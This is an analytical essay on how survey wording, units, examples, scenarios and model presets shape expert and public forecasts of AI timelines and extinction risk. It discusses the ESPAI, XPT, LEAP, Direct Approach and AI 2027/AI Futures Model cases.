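Like the flexible curves, the other standard distributions that Adamczewski tried barely changed the combined forecasts. A different measure of how well a curve fits also made little difference. This is more reassuring for the years between a person's answers than for later years. People who gave probabilities for FAOL were not asked about any date more than 50 years away, so the 2116 forecast depends partly on extending their curves past that point.

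His methods and the original ones give very similar 50% dates when he analyses each question separately, so the move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from adding the FAOL answers. The switch to medians mainly affects the 20% and 80% dates.

He argues for combining them on practical grounds, since most readers will remember only one date and publishing two lets people choose whichever suits them. He adds that Grace and colleagues already combine people who gave years with people who gave probabilities, even though those formats also produce different forecasts. If different wording were reason enough to keep answers apart, he argues, they should report four curves instead of two.

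The two formats at least share a definition of the event, but HLMI and FAOL do not. If respondents understood them as different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Equal weighting also assumes that both questions measure researchers' views equally well, and adding a third wording would change the result again even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

Mowshowitz would instead rely on the HLMI date and use FAOL only to track changes over time, because he thinks researchers probably reasoned more clearly about HLMI. A third estimate partly supports him. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and how long that had taken. Extrapolating each person's rate of progress gave a median of 19 years to human level, much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for FAOL.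 But reaching human level in one area is less demanding than reaching it at every task. People also may not think more clearly when asked about "every task" than when they have just considered five actual jobs.

Until an experiment separates the effect of the wording from that of the warm-up questions, it is safer to publish both dates, each with its definition. A combined date can be added but should not replace them, because it would hide changes that only one group reported. For example, between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier while the FAOL forecast moved 28 years later.

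## Do units, examples and set scenarios move forecasts about AI?

The largest known effect of question format on a forecast about AI concerns the risk of extinction rather than a date. It comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In this 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, how likely various disasters were. For comparison, the institute put similar questions to 912 college graduates recruited through the survey website Prolific.

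### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then gave the same group a different form, which listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The form asked them to give the chance of each disaster as "1-in-X".

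| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Graduates, in percent | Graduates, as "1 in X" with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

Since 5% is 1 in 20, the median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000.

The follow-up changed the unit and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. It also had no control group. People asked the same question again after reading about rare events may conclude that their first answer was too high.

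The examples probably explain much of the effect. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in which the institute removed the rarest events from the list. Several people then gave the lowest probability still on it. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything here" and taken their number from the list. Karger was unsure whether such people are badly calibrated or just want to say that the risk is very low.

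Percentages can distort the same message in the other direction. Karger recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, and then suggested about 15%. A 15% chance of human extinction is very high, but the number looks small on a scale from 0 to 100.

Examples can also supply useful information. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting, and she first guessed below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 he gave as the answer. One guess is weak evidence, but her new estimate went past the lightning figure and towards the truth, which a simple pull towards an anchor would not explain.

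### Small chances of early arrival

If the effect carries over to AI timelines, it should matter most for the earliest years. A forecaster who thinks full automation next year is very unlikely might write 3% on a form that asks for percentages and 1 in 10,000 on one that mentions lightning. For the forecaster in the table near the start, replacing the 3% for 2027 with almost nothing and leaving the other years alone moves the median only from 2034 to 2036. But someone deciding whether to prepare for automation within a year would see a risk 300 times smaller.

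The choice of units is less likely to move forecasts in the middle of the curve, because "50%" and "1 in 2" are equally familiar. In ESPAI, only the fixed-years group has to state small probabilities. Its median answer for the chance of FAOL within 10 years was 0%, but someone who writes 0% might mean 1 in 300 or 1 in 300 million.

### Would experts do the same?

ESPAI also asks AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe outcomes, and their median answer in 2023 was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives reasons to doubt that the researchers mean something far smaller. Someone whose true guess is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if an answer of 50% were a confused attempt at a tiny number. If the answers were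 inflated by mistake, Grace would also expect people to lower them as they thought more about the subject and came across other rare events. But researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than the others' estimates.

The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the graduates' median was also 5% before it fell sharply. The comparison with researchers who have thought hard about AI also has a flaw, since people who already find AI dangerous are more likely to spend time on the question. Grace's best point is that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. The follow-up shows that at least one of the graduates' two answers is wrong by an enormous factor, but it doesn't show which.

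An institute staff member, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be weaker in the tournament itself, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" form on experts or superforecasters, and Grace knew of no other observation of the effect in any group. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of asking about low probabilities among its research priorities. A clean test would randomly assign people to four groups, using either percentages or "1 in X", with or without examples. Including some events with known frequencies,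 like bee stings, would also show which form produces more accurate answers. Karger described early results from a project of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking did better than others, though it had forecasts from only a few hundred people at that point.

Units and examples often make little difference when the quantities are less extreme. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* asked people to forecast the results of studies in development economics. It randomly varied the reference values in the examples, the units, the width of the slider, and whether people answered with a slider or a text box. These changes had little effect on the forecasts, except that wider sliders led to higher ones.

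### Three scenarios for 2030

The institute now surveys experts regularly through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions, which ask for a probability, a single estimate, or three values that the participant thinks the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Participants also explain their reasoning and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

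One question in the first survey described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews at the level of a capable doctoral student and makes three-minute songs as good as a major record label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. On average, the experts assigned 28% to slow, 49% to moderate and 23% to rapid.

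Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the survey's slow scenario already includes a lot of progress. The survey had no scenario in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly, so it could have anchored people on fast progress. As evidence that the slow scenario assumed too much, Bouchard cited forecasters on Metaculus, who did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

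Murphy replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could still choose it. The instructions acknowledged that people might disagree with the descriptions. He also argued that adding scenarios would lengthen an already long question, that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

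The "best match" wording deals with part of the objection by making the slow option an open-ended bin, like "after 2070 or never" on a form about dates, so everyone has an answer. But open-ended bins can still influence how people divide their probability. If the form had a fourth option, "little progress since 2025", the partition dependence formula with the same illustrative weight of 0.7 would raise the total for slow progress or less from 28% to 33% and lower rapid progress from 23% to 20.5%. These changes are modest, but the formula leaves out the effect of the label. Calling so much progress "slow" may lead people to see it as the least they should expect, much as people took the list of television hours as a guide to what was normal.

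Murphy and Bouchard could not settle how large these effects were, because everyone saw the same three scenarios. Separately, progress in software since 2025 has made the software part of the slow scenario look less ambitious. Murphy wrote that LEAP was testing framing and would publish more about the tests, but the institute does not appear to have released any results.

The Forecasting Research Institute has kept using scenarios. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), on the ninth survey, reports forecasts of various risks that assume a particular scenario for AI progress. The scenarios don't have to cover every possibility, because forecasters take one as given. The descriptions still matter, because a more extreme description of rapid progress would presumably lead to higher forecasts of risk.

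### A share of panelists is not a probability

The scenario question had another problem, unrelated to anchoring. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario. But the form had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. As Bouchard pointed out, expecting a candidate to get 55% of the vote is different from thinking the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

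The forum writer titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Suppose, adapting one of titotal's examples, that an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

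That is her best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as LEAP does. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Neither answer is the probability she gives to rapid progress, which is 23%.

More worryingly, the form gives no way to distinguish an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance from one who thinks it has only about a 4% chance. Both would answer 23% if the first trusts the panel to be unanimous and right and the second has the expectations about the panel described above.

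Many people probably answered a simpler question than the one they were asked. The scenarios take up more than three pages, with no reminder at the end of what to forecast, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. Nobody knows how many people simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, but if most did, the original report was closer to their beliefs than the question's literal wording suggests.

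After this criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended the design by arguing that "rapid progress" has no objective test, so asking about the panel's future verdict lets the institute score the forecasts. He also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point. The mistake affected one question out of 18, though it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole. titotal suggested asking people directly for the probability of each scenario, and adding a separate question about the panel that the institute can score.

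### LEAP's dates for AGI

The institute used a clearer version of the idea in its eighth survey, in April and May 2026. It asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen. A majority will either agree or not, so the answer is a real probability, though it still depends on how the panel will judge the evidence as well as on what AI can do.

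The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters for the milestone. The milestone was a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as human labour.

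These dates are easy to misread because they are conditional on a majority agreeing before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. A 50% conditional chance by 2050 therefore implies an overall chance of roughly 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5%. The experts' conditional curve reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and a straight line between those points passes 62.5% in about 2057. This is approximate, since the medians may come from different people, but it puts the unconditional median about seven years after the headline date.

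Despite its title, the report has no earlier AGI dates for comparison. The question it repeated was about AI's impact by 2040, measured on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale gives examples for its levels, such as credit cards for level 7, electricity for level 8 and agriculture for level 9. Over nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, counting only the 264 people who answered both times. The examples may have influenced both sets of answers, but the scale stayed the same, so it can't easily explain the rise.

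### Do current values hold forecasts near the present?

LEAP shows panelists historical data for its questions. This gives everyone the same facts, but a current value might also anchor their forecasts.

One of these values later changed. The first surveys told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. A newer version of the study behind the 2% gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, so Murphy and colleagues compare the forecast with the midpoint, 4.1%, which implies that experts expect use to grow about fourfold. But the experts had seen 2%, so they were forecasting ninefold growth. Had they seen 4.1% instead, they would have answered about 37% if they were thinking in multiples, but still 18% if they had a level of use in mind. Showing 2% to a random half of a new group and 4.1% to the other half would distinguish these possibilities.

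The experts' forecasts on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do, were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey that asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this was five of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost 7 points.

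The forecasting error on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is harder to attribute to a small test. The median expert forecast a best score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Models reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Forecasters who started from a benchmark's current record and adjusted too little would guess too low, because the record can only stay the same or rise. The public's lower forecast also fits this explanation, since people who know less about a subject tend to rely more on an anchor. But forecasters who sincerely believed that progress would slow down would make the same errors, and the public may expect less of AI than experts do.

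Not all forecasts of other quantities stay close to current values. In the late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to total 92 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, up from 36 in 2024. But the median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to make up 7.8% of new hires at top technology companies in 2040, compared with 7% now. That share was 15% as recently as 2023, so experts could have expected a recovery. An anchor might explain why they didn't, but so might some panelists' view that companies will use AI instead of junior staff.

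The eighth survey offers a better clue. It asked about the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that AI can complete 80% of the time. This measure comes from METR, which tests AI systems, and the survey gave its current value as 1.5 hours.

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Year when AI reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
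| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups gave nearly the same forecasts for 2026, but their dates for the 8-hour mark differed by up to nine years. Everyone may have based their short-term forecast on the displayed value, either because it anchored them or because it was a sensible place to start. The 2026 forecasts were probably too cautious, because on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

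The experts' two answers also imply different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. At that rate AI would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The experts may have sincerely expected progress to slow after 2026. The change of format could also have contributed, since they gave one answer in hours and the other as a year. Anchoring on 1.5 hours can't easily explain the gap, because they had already forecast more than a doubling within the year.

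## How far do a timeline model's preset values decide its answer?

LEAP's panelists had to extrapolate in their heads from a time horizon of 1.5 hours to a date. An interactive timeline model does this kind of calculation on a web page. The inputs are already filled in, and the date updates when a visitor changes one of them.

Most such models compare the supply of effective compute with an estimate of how much the milestone needs. Effective compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system, adjusted for algorithms that get more out of each calculation. The model's forecast is the year when the supply passes that estimate.

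Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, and effective compute grows tenfold every two years. The milestone is then six years away. A visitor who expects tenfold growth to take four years gets 12 years. One who keeps the original growth rate but thinks the milestone needs 10,000 times today's compute gets eight years.

Visitors can change the preset growth rate and compute requirement, but they can't as easily change the preset structure, meaning the equations and what they leave out. This model's structure assumes that growth stays steady and that enough compute is sufficient to reach the milestone. Someone who expects a lack of data to stall AI has no input for that, and can only account for it by entering a growth rate they don't believe in.

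The effect of a preset on a model is much easier to measure than the effect of a slider's starting year on a person. Anyone can run a model twice with one input changed, and the difference between the two dates is the effect of that change. This requires no random assignment, but it doesn't measure whether visitors believe the date.

### Five models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" uses reference quantities, the "anchors", to estimate how much compute it would take to train a system like the human brain. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built a model that keeps this kind of compute requirement and adds AI that speeds up AI research. The research organisation Epoch AI built a website for Davidson's model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the site's "playground", where users enter their own parameters, and its reports on 10,000 sampled combinations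 of values. Epoch AI has also made two models of its own, the Direct Approach and GATE.

| Model | What it calculates | What users can change | Median with its makers' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | When developers can afford to train a system like the brain | A spreadsheet, including the weight on each reference quantity | 2050 |
| Davidson (2023) | The same, with AI speeding up its own development | The model's parameters | 2040 |
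| Direct Approach (2023) | When AI can write work that judges can't tell from an expert's | Investment, hardware, algorithms and the compute requirement | 2036 |
| GATE (2025) | How investment in AI automates work and pays for more investment | Parameters, with add-ons such as investors' uncertainty | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | When AI can take over coding, and then AI research | Parameters, and whether the main trend is exponential or faster | Late 2030, with Lifland's inputs |

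The five dates are for different milestones, so they can't be compared directly. AI Futures gives the dates for Cotra, Davidson and GATE, and adds that Davidson's is already out of date. Compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with newer data the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The old inputs had made the median about ten years later.

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions rather than as forecasts, and considers the broad patterns more reliable than the numbers. Some settings also produce errors because the software fails to find the best solution, so Epoch suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a strange result persists.

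### Three new inputs and 29 years

The Direct Approach uses scientific work as its example of a transformative task. To estimate the training compute required, *T*, it starts with how much text a judge would have to read to reliably tell an AI system's work from an expert's. The preset range, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (pieces of words), came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff and uses the length of a typical scientific paper as a reference. Another poll estimated how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one, with a median of 53. Epoch AI calls this factor perhaps the most subjective input. An equation fitted to earlier language models then converts the length of text into *T*.

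For each year, the model multiplies the dollars a developer would spend on one training run (*I*), the calculations a dollar buys (*F*) and the improvement in algorithms (*A*). Transformative AI becomes achievable when

*A* × *I* × *F* > *T*.

The model draws each uncertain input at random from its range, calculates the year when the supply passes the requirement, and repeats this many times. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 is the share of runs in which that year is 2050 or earlier.

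In 2023, Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced three of the presets with forecasts from the XPT and changed nothing else.

| | Epoch AI's presets | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly progress in algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
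| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| **Median date** | **2036** | **2065** | **2052** |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending made the most difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress. In a rough calculation that uses the midpoints of the ranges and ignores better hardware, these two inputs increase effective compute about 4.4-fold a year with the presets and 1.5-fold with the superforecasters' inputs. A thousandfold increase then takes less than five years with the presets and almost 17 with the superforecasters' inputs.

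Nobody had asked the forecasters for these inputs, so Hadshar inferred the growth in spending from their forecasts of the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2024 and 2050, and the progress in algorithms from their forecasts about an image recognition test. The ranges aren't quite comparable, because Epoch AI's cover 80% of the probability and the forecasters' cover 90%. Hadshar's post also lists two different presets for algorithms, apparently because Epoch AI revised that value in July 2023. The model's results vary somewhat at random between runs, so the dates are averages of five runs.

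The tournament closed in October 2022, before some of the research behind the presets, and its spending forecasts already looked low by the following year. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, while Epoch AI put the largest training run of 2023 at about $60 million. One team wrote in its summary that its lower spending forecasts "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier". Replacing a preset with a person's forecast may therefore only swap one starting value for another.

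### What the new inputs left out

The forecasters also answered a direct question about transformative AI in a survey after the tournament. The superforecasters' median probability for 2070 was 3.75%, and the experts' was 16%. A superforecaster who entered those three inputs and left the others at their preset values would have seen 53%, which is 14 times the superforecasters' median answer to the direct question.

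Some of this gap comes from definitions. Epoch AI's definition covers AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely, and its model counts such AI as having arrived once developers have enough effective compute to train it. The survey's definition was a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak, which also requires businesses to use the technology and the economy to respond.

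To see how much the definitions could explain, suppose that only transformative AI, as Epoch AI defines it, could make output grow so fast. A superforecaster who accepted the model's 53% could then still answer 3.75%, but only by giving such AI a 7% chance of producing that growth by 2070 (3.75 ÷ 53). The same calculation gives 25% for the experts, which someone who expects regulation and slow adoption might believe. It is harder to believe that the typical superforecaster would put the chance at 7%, since such AI is by definition comparable to the industrial revolution.

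The presets gave 76% by 2070, and the three new inputs lowered that by 23 points. The result was still 49 points above the superforecasters' direct answer. That gap combines the effects of the definitions, the presets that Hadshar did not replace (such as the compute requirement) and the model's structure, including its assumption that enough compute guarantees transformative AI. We can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed, but it does show that people can correct the inputs they know about and still get an answer they reject.

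It doesn't show that the direct answers are right. In the main tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance of the same economic growth by 2100, but they later gave a higher chance, 3.75%, of it happening by 2070. Their probabilities may be too unstable to judge the model against.

In July 2023, Epoch AI adjusted the requirement in the Direct Approach to reflect that the largest training runs had not produced transformative AI. Because the method gives an upper limit rather than a best guess, the code also automatically shifts the estimated requirements towards lower values. In October 2023, Epoch AI changed its presets for investment and algorithms. The page now shows a median of 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. In March 2024, Epoch AI switched off the interactive inputs because they didn't work with its new website. The code is still public, but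 visitors who don't run it themselves can now see only the answer the presets give.

### A curve that reaches infinity

A dispute about another model concerned its structure. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, together with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". A superhuman coder can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. That June, titotal, the forum writer who explained the error in the LEAP report, published a long critique of the model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* sets out the main objections and answers them.

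The simpler version of the model extends METR's trend in time horizons. It gave 45% weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *t* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take

*t* × (1 − *d*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *d*) months.

When *d* is below 1, this total never exceeds *t* ÷ (1 − *d*), however many doublings there are. The model's central values were 4.5 months for *t* and 0.9 for *d*, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

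Suppose a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The table leaves out the further effect of AI speeding up research.

| Time horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 59 months | 34 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 49 | 221 months | 45 months |

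On the superexponential curve, an AI system that can manage only 15 nanoseconds of human work is less than a year behind one that can manage 15 minutes, even though the first system would be useless. titotal concluded that the curve largely determines the predicted date, regardless of what AI can do today.

The AI Futures Project accepts the algebra but argues that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. It reasons that the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI is, so a less capable system should start on an earlier, slower part of the same curve. A user who thinks METR's measurement is too high might halve the starting value to 7.5 minutes. That change alone delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about one month. If the user also lengthens the first doubling from 4.5 to 5 months, as the project recommends, the delay is five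 months.

That is a fair defence of the curve, but it doesn't help users who don't know the two inputs belong together. Critics of *AI 2027* sometimes missed the problem too. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a forum user recalls setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, without noticing quite how strange the curve was.

The curve's date is also very sensitive to *d*, which rests on little data. Eli Lifland later estimated how much easier doublings become, without looking at what his estimates implied for the model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied a *d* of about 0.93, and comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years implied about 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with a *d* of 0.93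 and after 15 months with 0.7. Lifland chose 0.92 for the next model, partly because 0.7 fitted past data poorly.

The main argument for superexponential growth is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. This is a good reason to expect the change, but it doesn't establish when it starts or which of many possible curves growth would follow. The AI Futures Project concedes that its original reasoning was underdeveloped and that it had spent little time on other curves, but it still thinks it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

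titotal also found a bug in how the code estimated the speed-up from AI doing AI research. Fixing it moved the median nine months later. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the group's own, the median with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

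### Inputs or structure?

The AI Futures Model replaced this model in December 2025, and its makers analyzed why the forecast dates changed. With Lifland's central inputs and superexponential growth, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
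| Less help from AI before it can take over coding | 2 years |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

The top two rows are changes to inputs. The others are mainly changes to structure, including a correction for research getting harder as the easy improvements run out. So about three of the five years came from changes that a visitor to the old model could have made only by rewriting its equations.

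The new website lets visitors choose an exponential trend, so they can adjust part of the model's structure. AI Futures reports that when Daniel Kokotajlo did this and left his other inputs unchanged, his date for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, to match recent progress, the date became 2030. An exponential trend with a short doubling time can therefore give roughly the same date as a faster-growing trend with a longer one, so two people can agree on a date and still disagree about how AI will develop.

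### What modellers do with their own output

That December, Lifland adjusted the model's estimate from late 2030 to mid 2032 and its 90% point from 2062 to 2085, so he thought the model was too confident as well as too early. He had made a similar change to the *AI 2027* model, giving a median of 2030 when the output was December 2028, and felt that the later corrections had proved him right.

Kokotajlo intuitively expected coding to be automated sooner than the model's date. He wrote that he was "mostly just going with what the model says rather than my intuitions", and lengthened his timeline. He kept the model's median but widened the range around it, with a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

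Both men started from the model's number and adjusted it modestly or not at all. This looks like anchoring, but they had built the model, chosen its inputs and spent months on the question, so they had better reasons to trust its number than anyone has to trust a number from a wheel of fortune. A single forecast can't show whether they adjusted too little.

Their beliefs also shaped the model. In the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026), Lifland recalls that the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The group worked on the scenario and the supporting research at the same time, so the published model partly explained a date its makers already found plausible. In a footnote to its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admits that its members may have unknowingly chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while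 choosing, although Lifland saw the output of a simplified model before setting some of his inputs.

### Three methods in 2026

Between December and April, the modellers mostly changed inputs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a newer version of METR's data and a shorter doubling time for time horizons, down from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Measurements supported the shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo also made a judgment to cut the time horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The forecasts are for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Together, the changes moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid 2030.

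In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways of setting the requirement. One projects forward the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other projects forward coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They gave uplift the most weight because they thought it was clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than how long its time horizon would be. Uplift is also the default on the website, where visitors can choose another version from a dropdown menu.

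A simplified version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the uplift's excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The same arithmetic shows how the answer changes when one input changes at a time.

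| Kokotajlo's inputs, with one change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| No change | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift must reach 32 | September 2028 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The table's estimates of present uplift come from a METR study and an internal Anthropic survey. The study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4, which may be too high. The difference between these estimates moves the date by 20 months. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's central value, moves it by only four months, because uplift grows exponentially and so rises from 20 to 32 quickly.

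All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a weaker reason than agreement between three separate models would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and the methods share the model's assumptions about compute and about AI speeding up research. The final medians for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, so the dates still varied more between forecasters than between methods.

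The August update also changed what the dates mean. They now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Before the update, the documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Users could not have discovered this difference from the inputs on the page.

### When the model is surprised

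The dates changed again within three months. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the set, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

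All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is more demanding than automating coding. Judged by his current forecast, Lifland's cautious adjustment in December 2025 went in the wrong direction. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

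The forecasters relied partly on simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid 2028. They also used the existing model but discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate, which left a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the median was later.

Filtering a model's runs to fit new evidence is sensible if the model's structure is right. But the remaining runs come from the extreme 4% or so, where unusual combinations of inputs happened to produce fast progress. If the model missed the acceleration because an equation was wrong, those runs match the present for the wrong reasons and may predict 2027 poorly. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the miss, involving both inputs and structure, and reached no firm conclusion.

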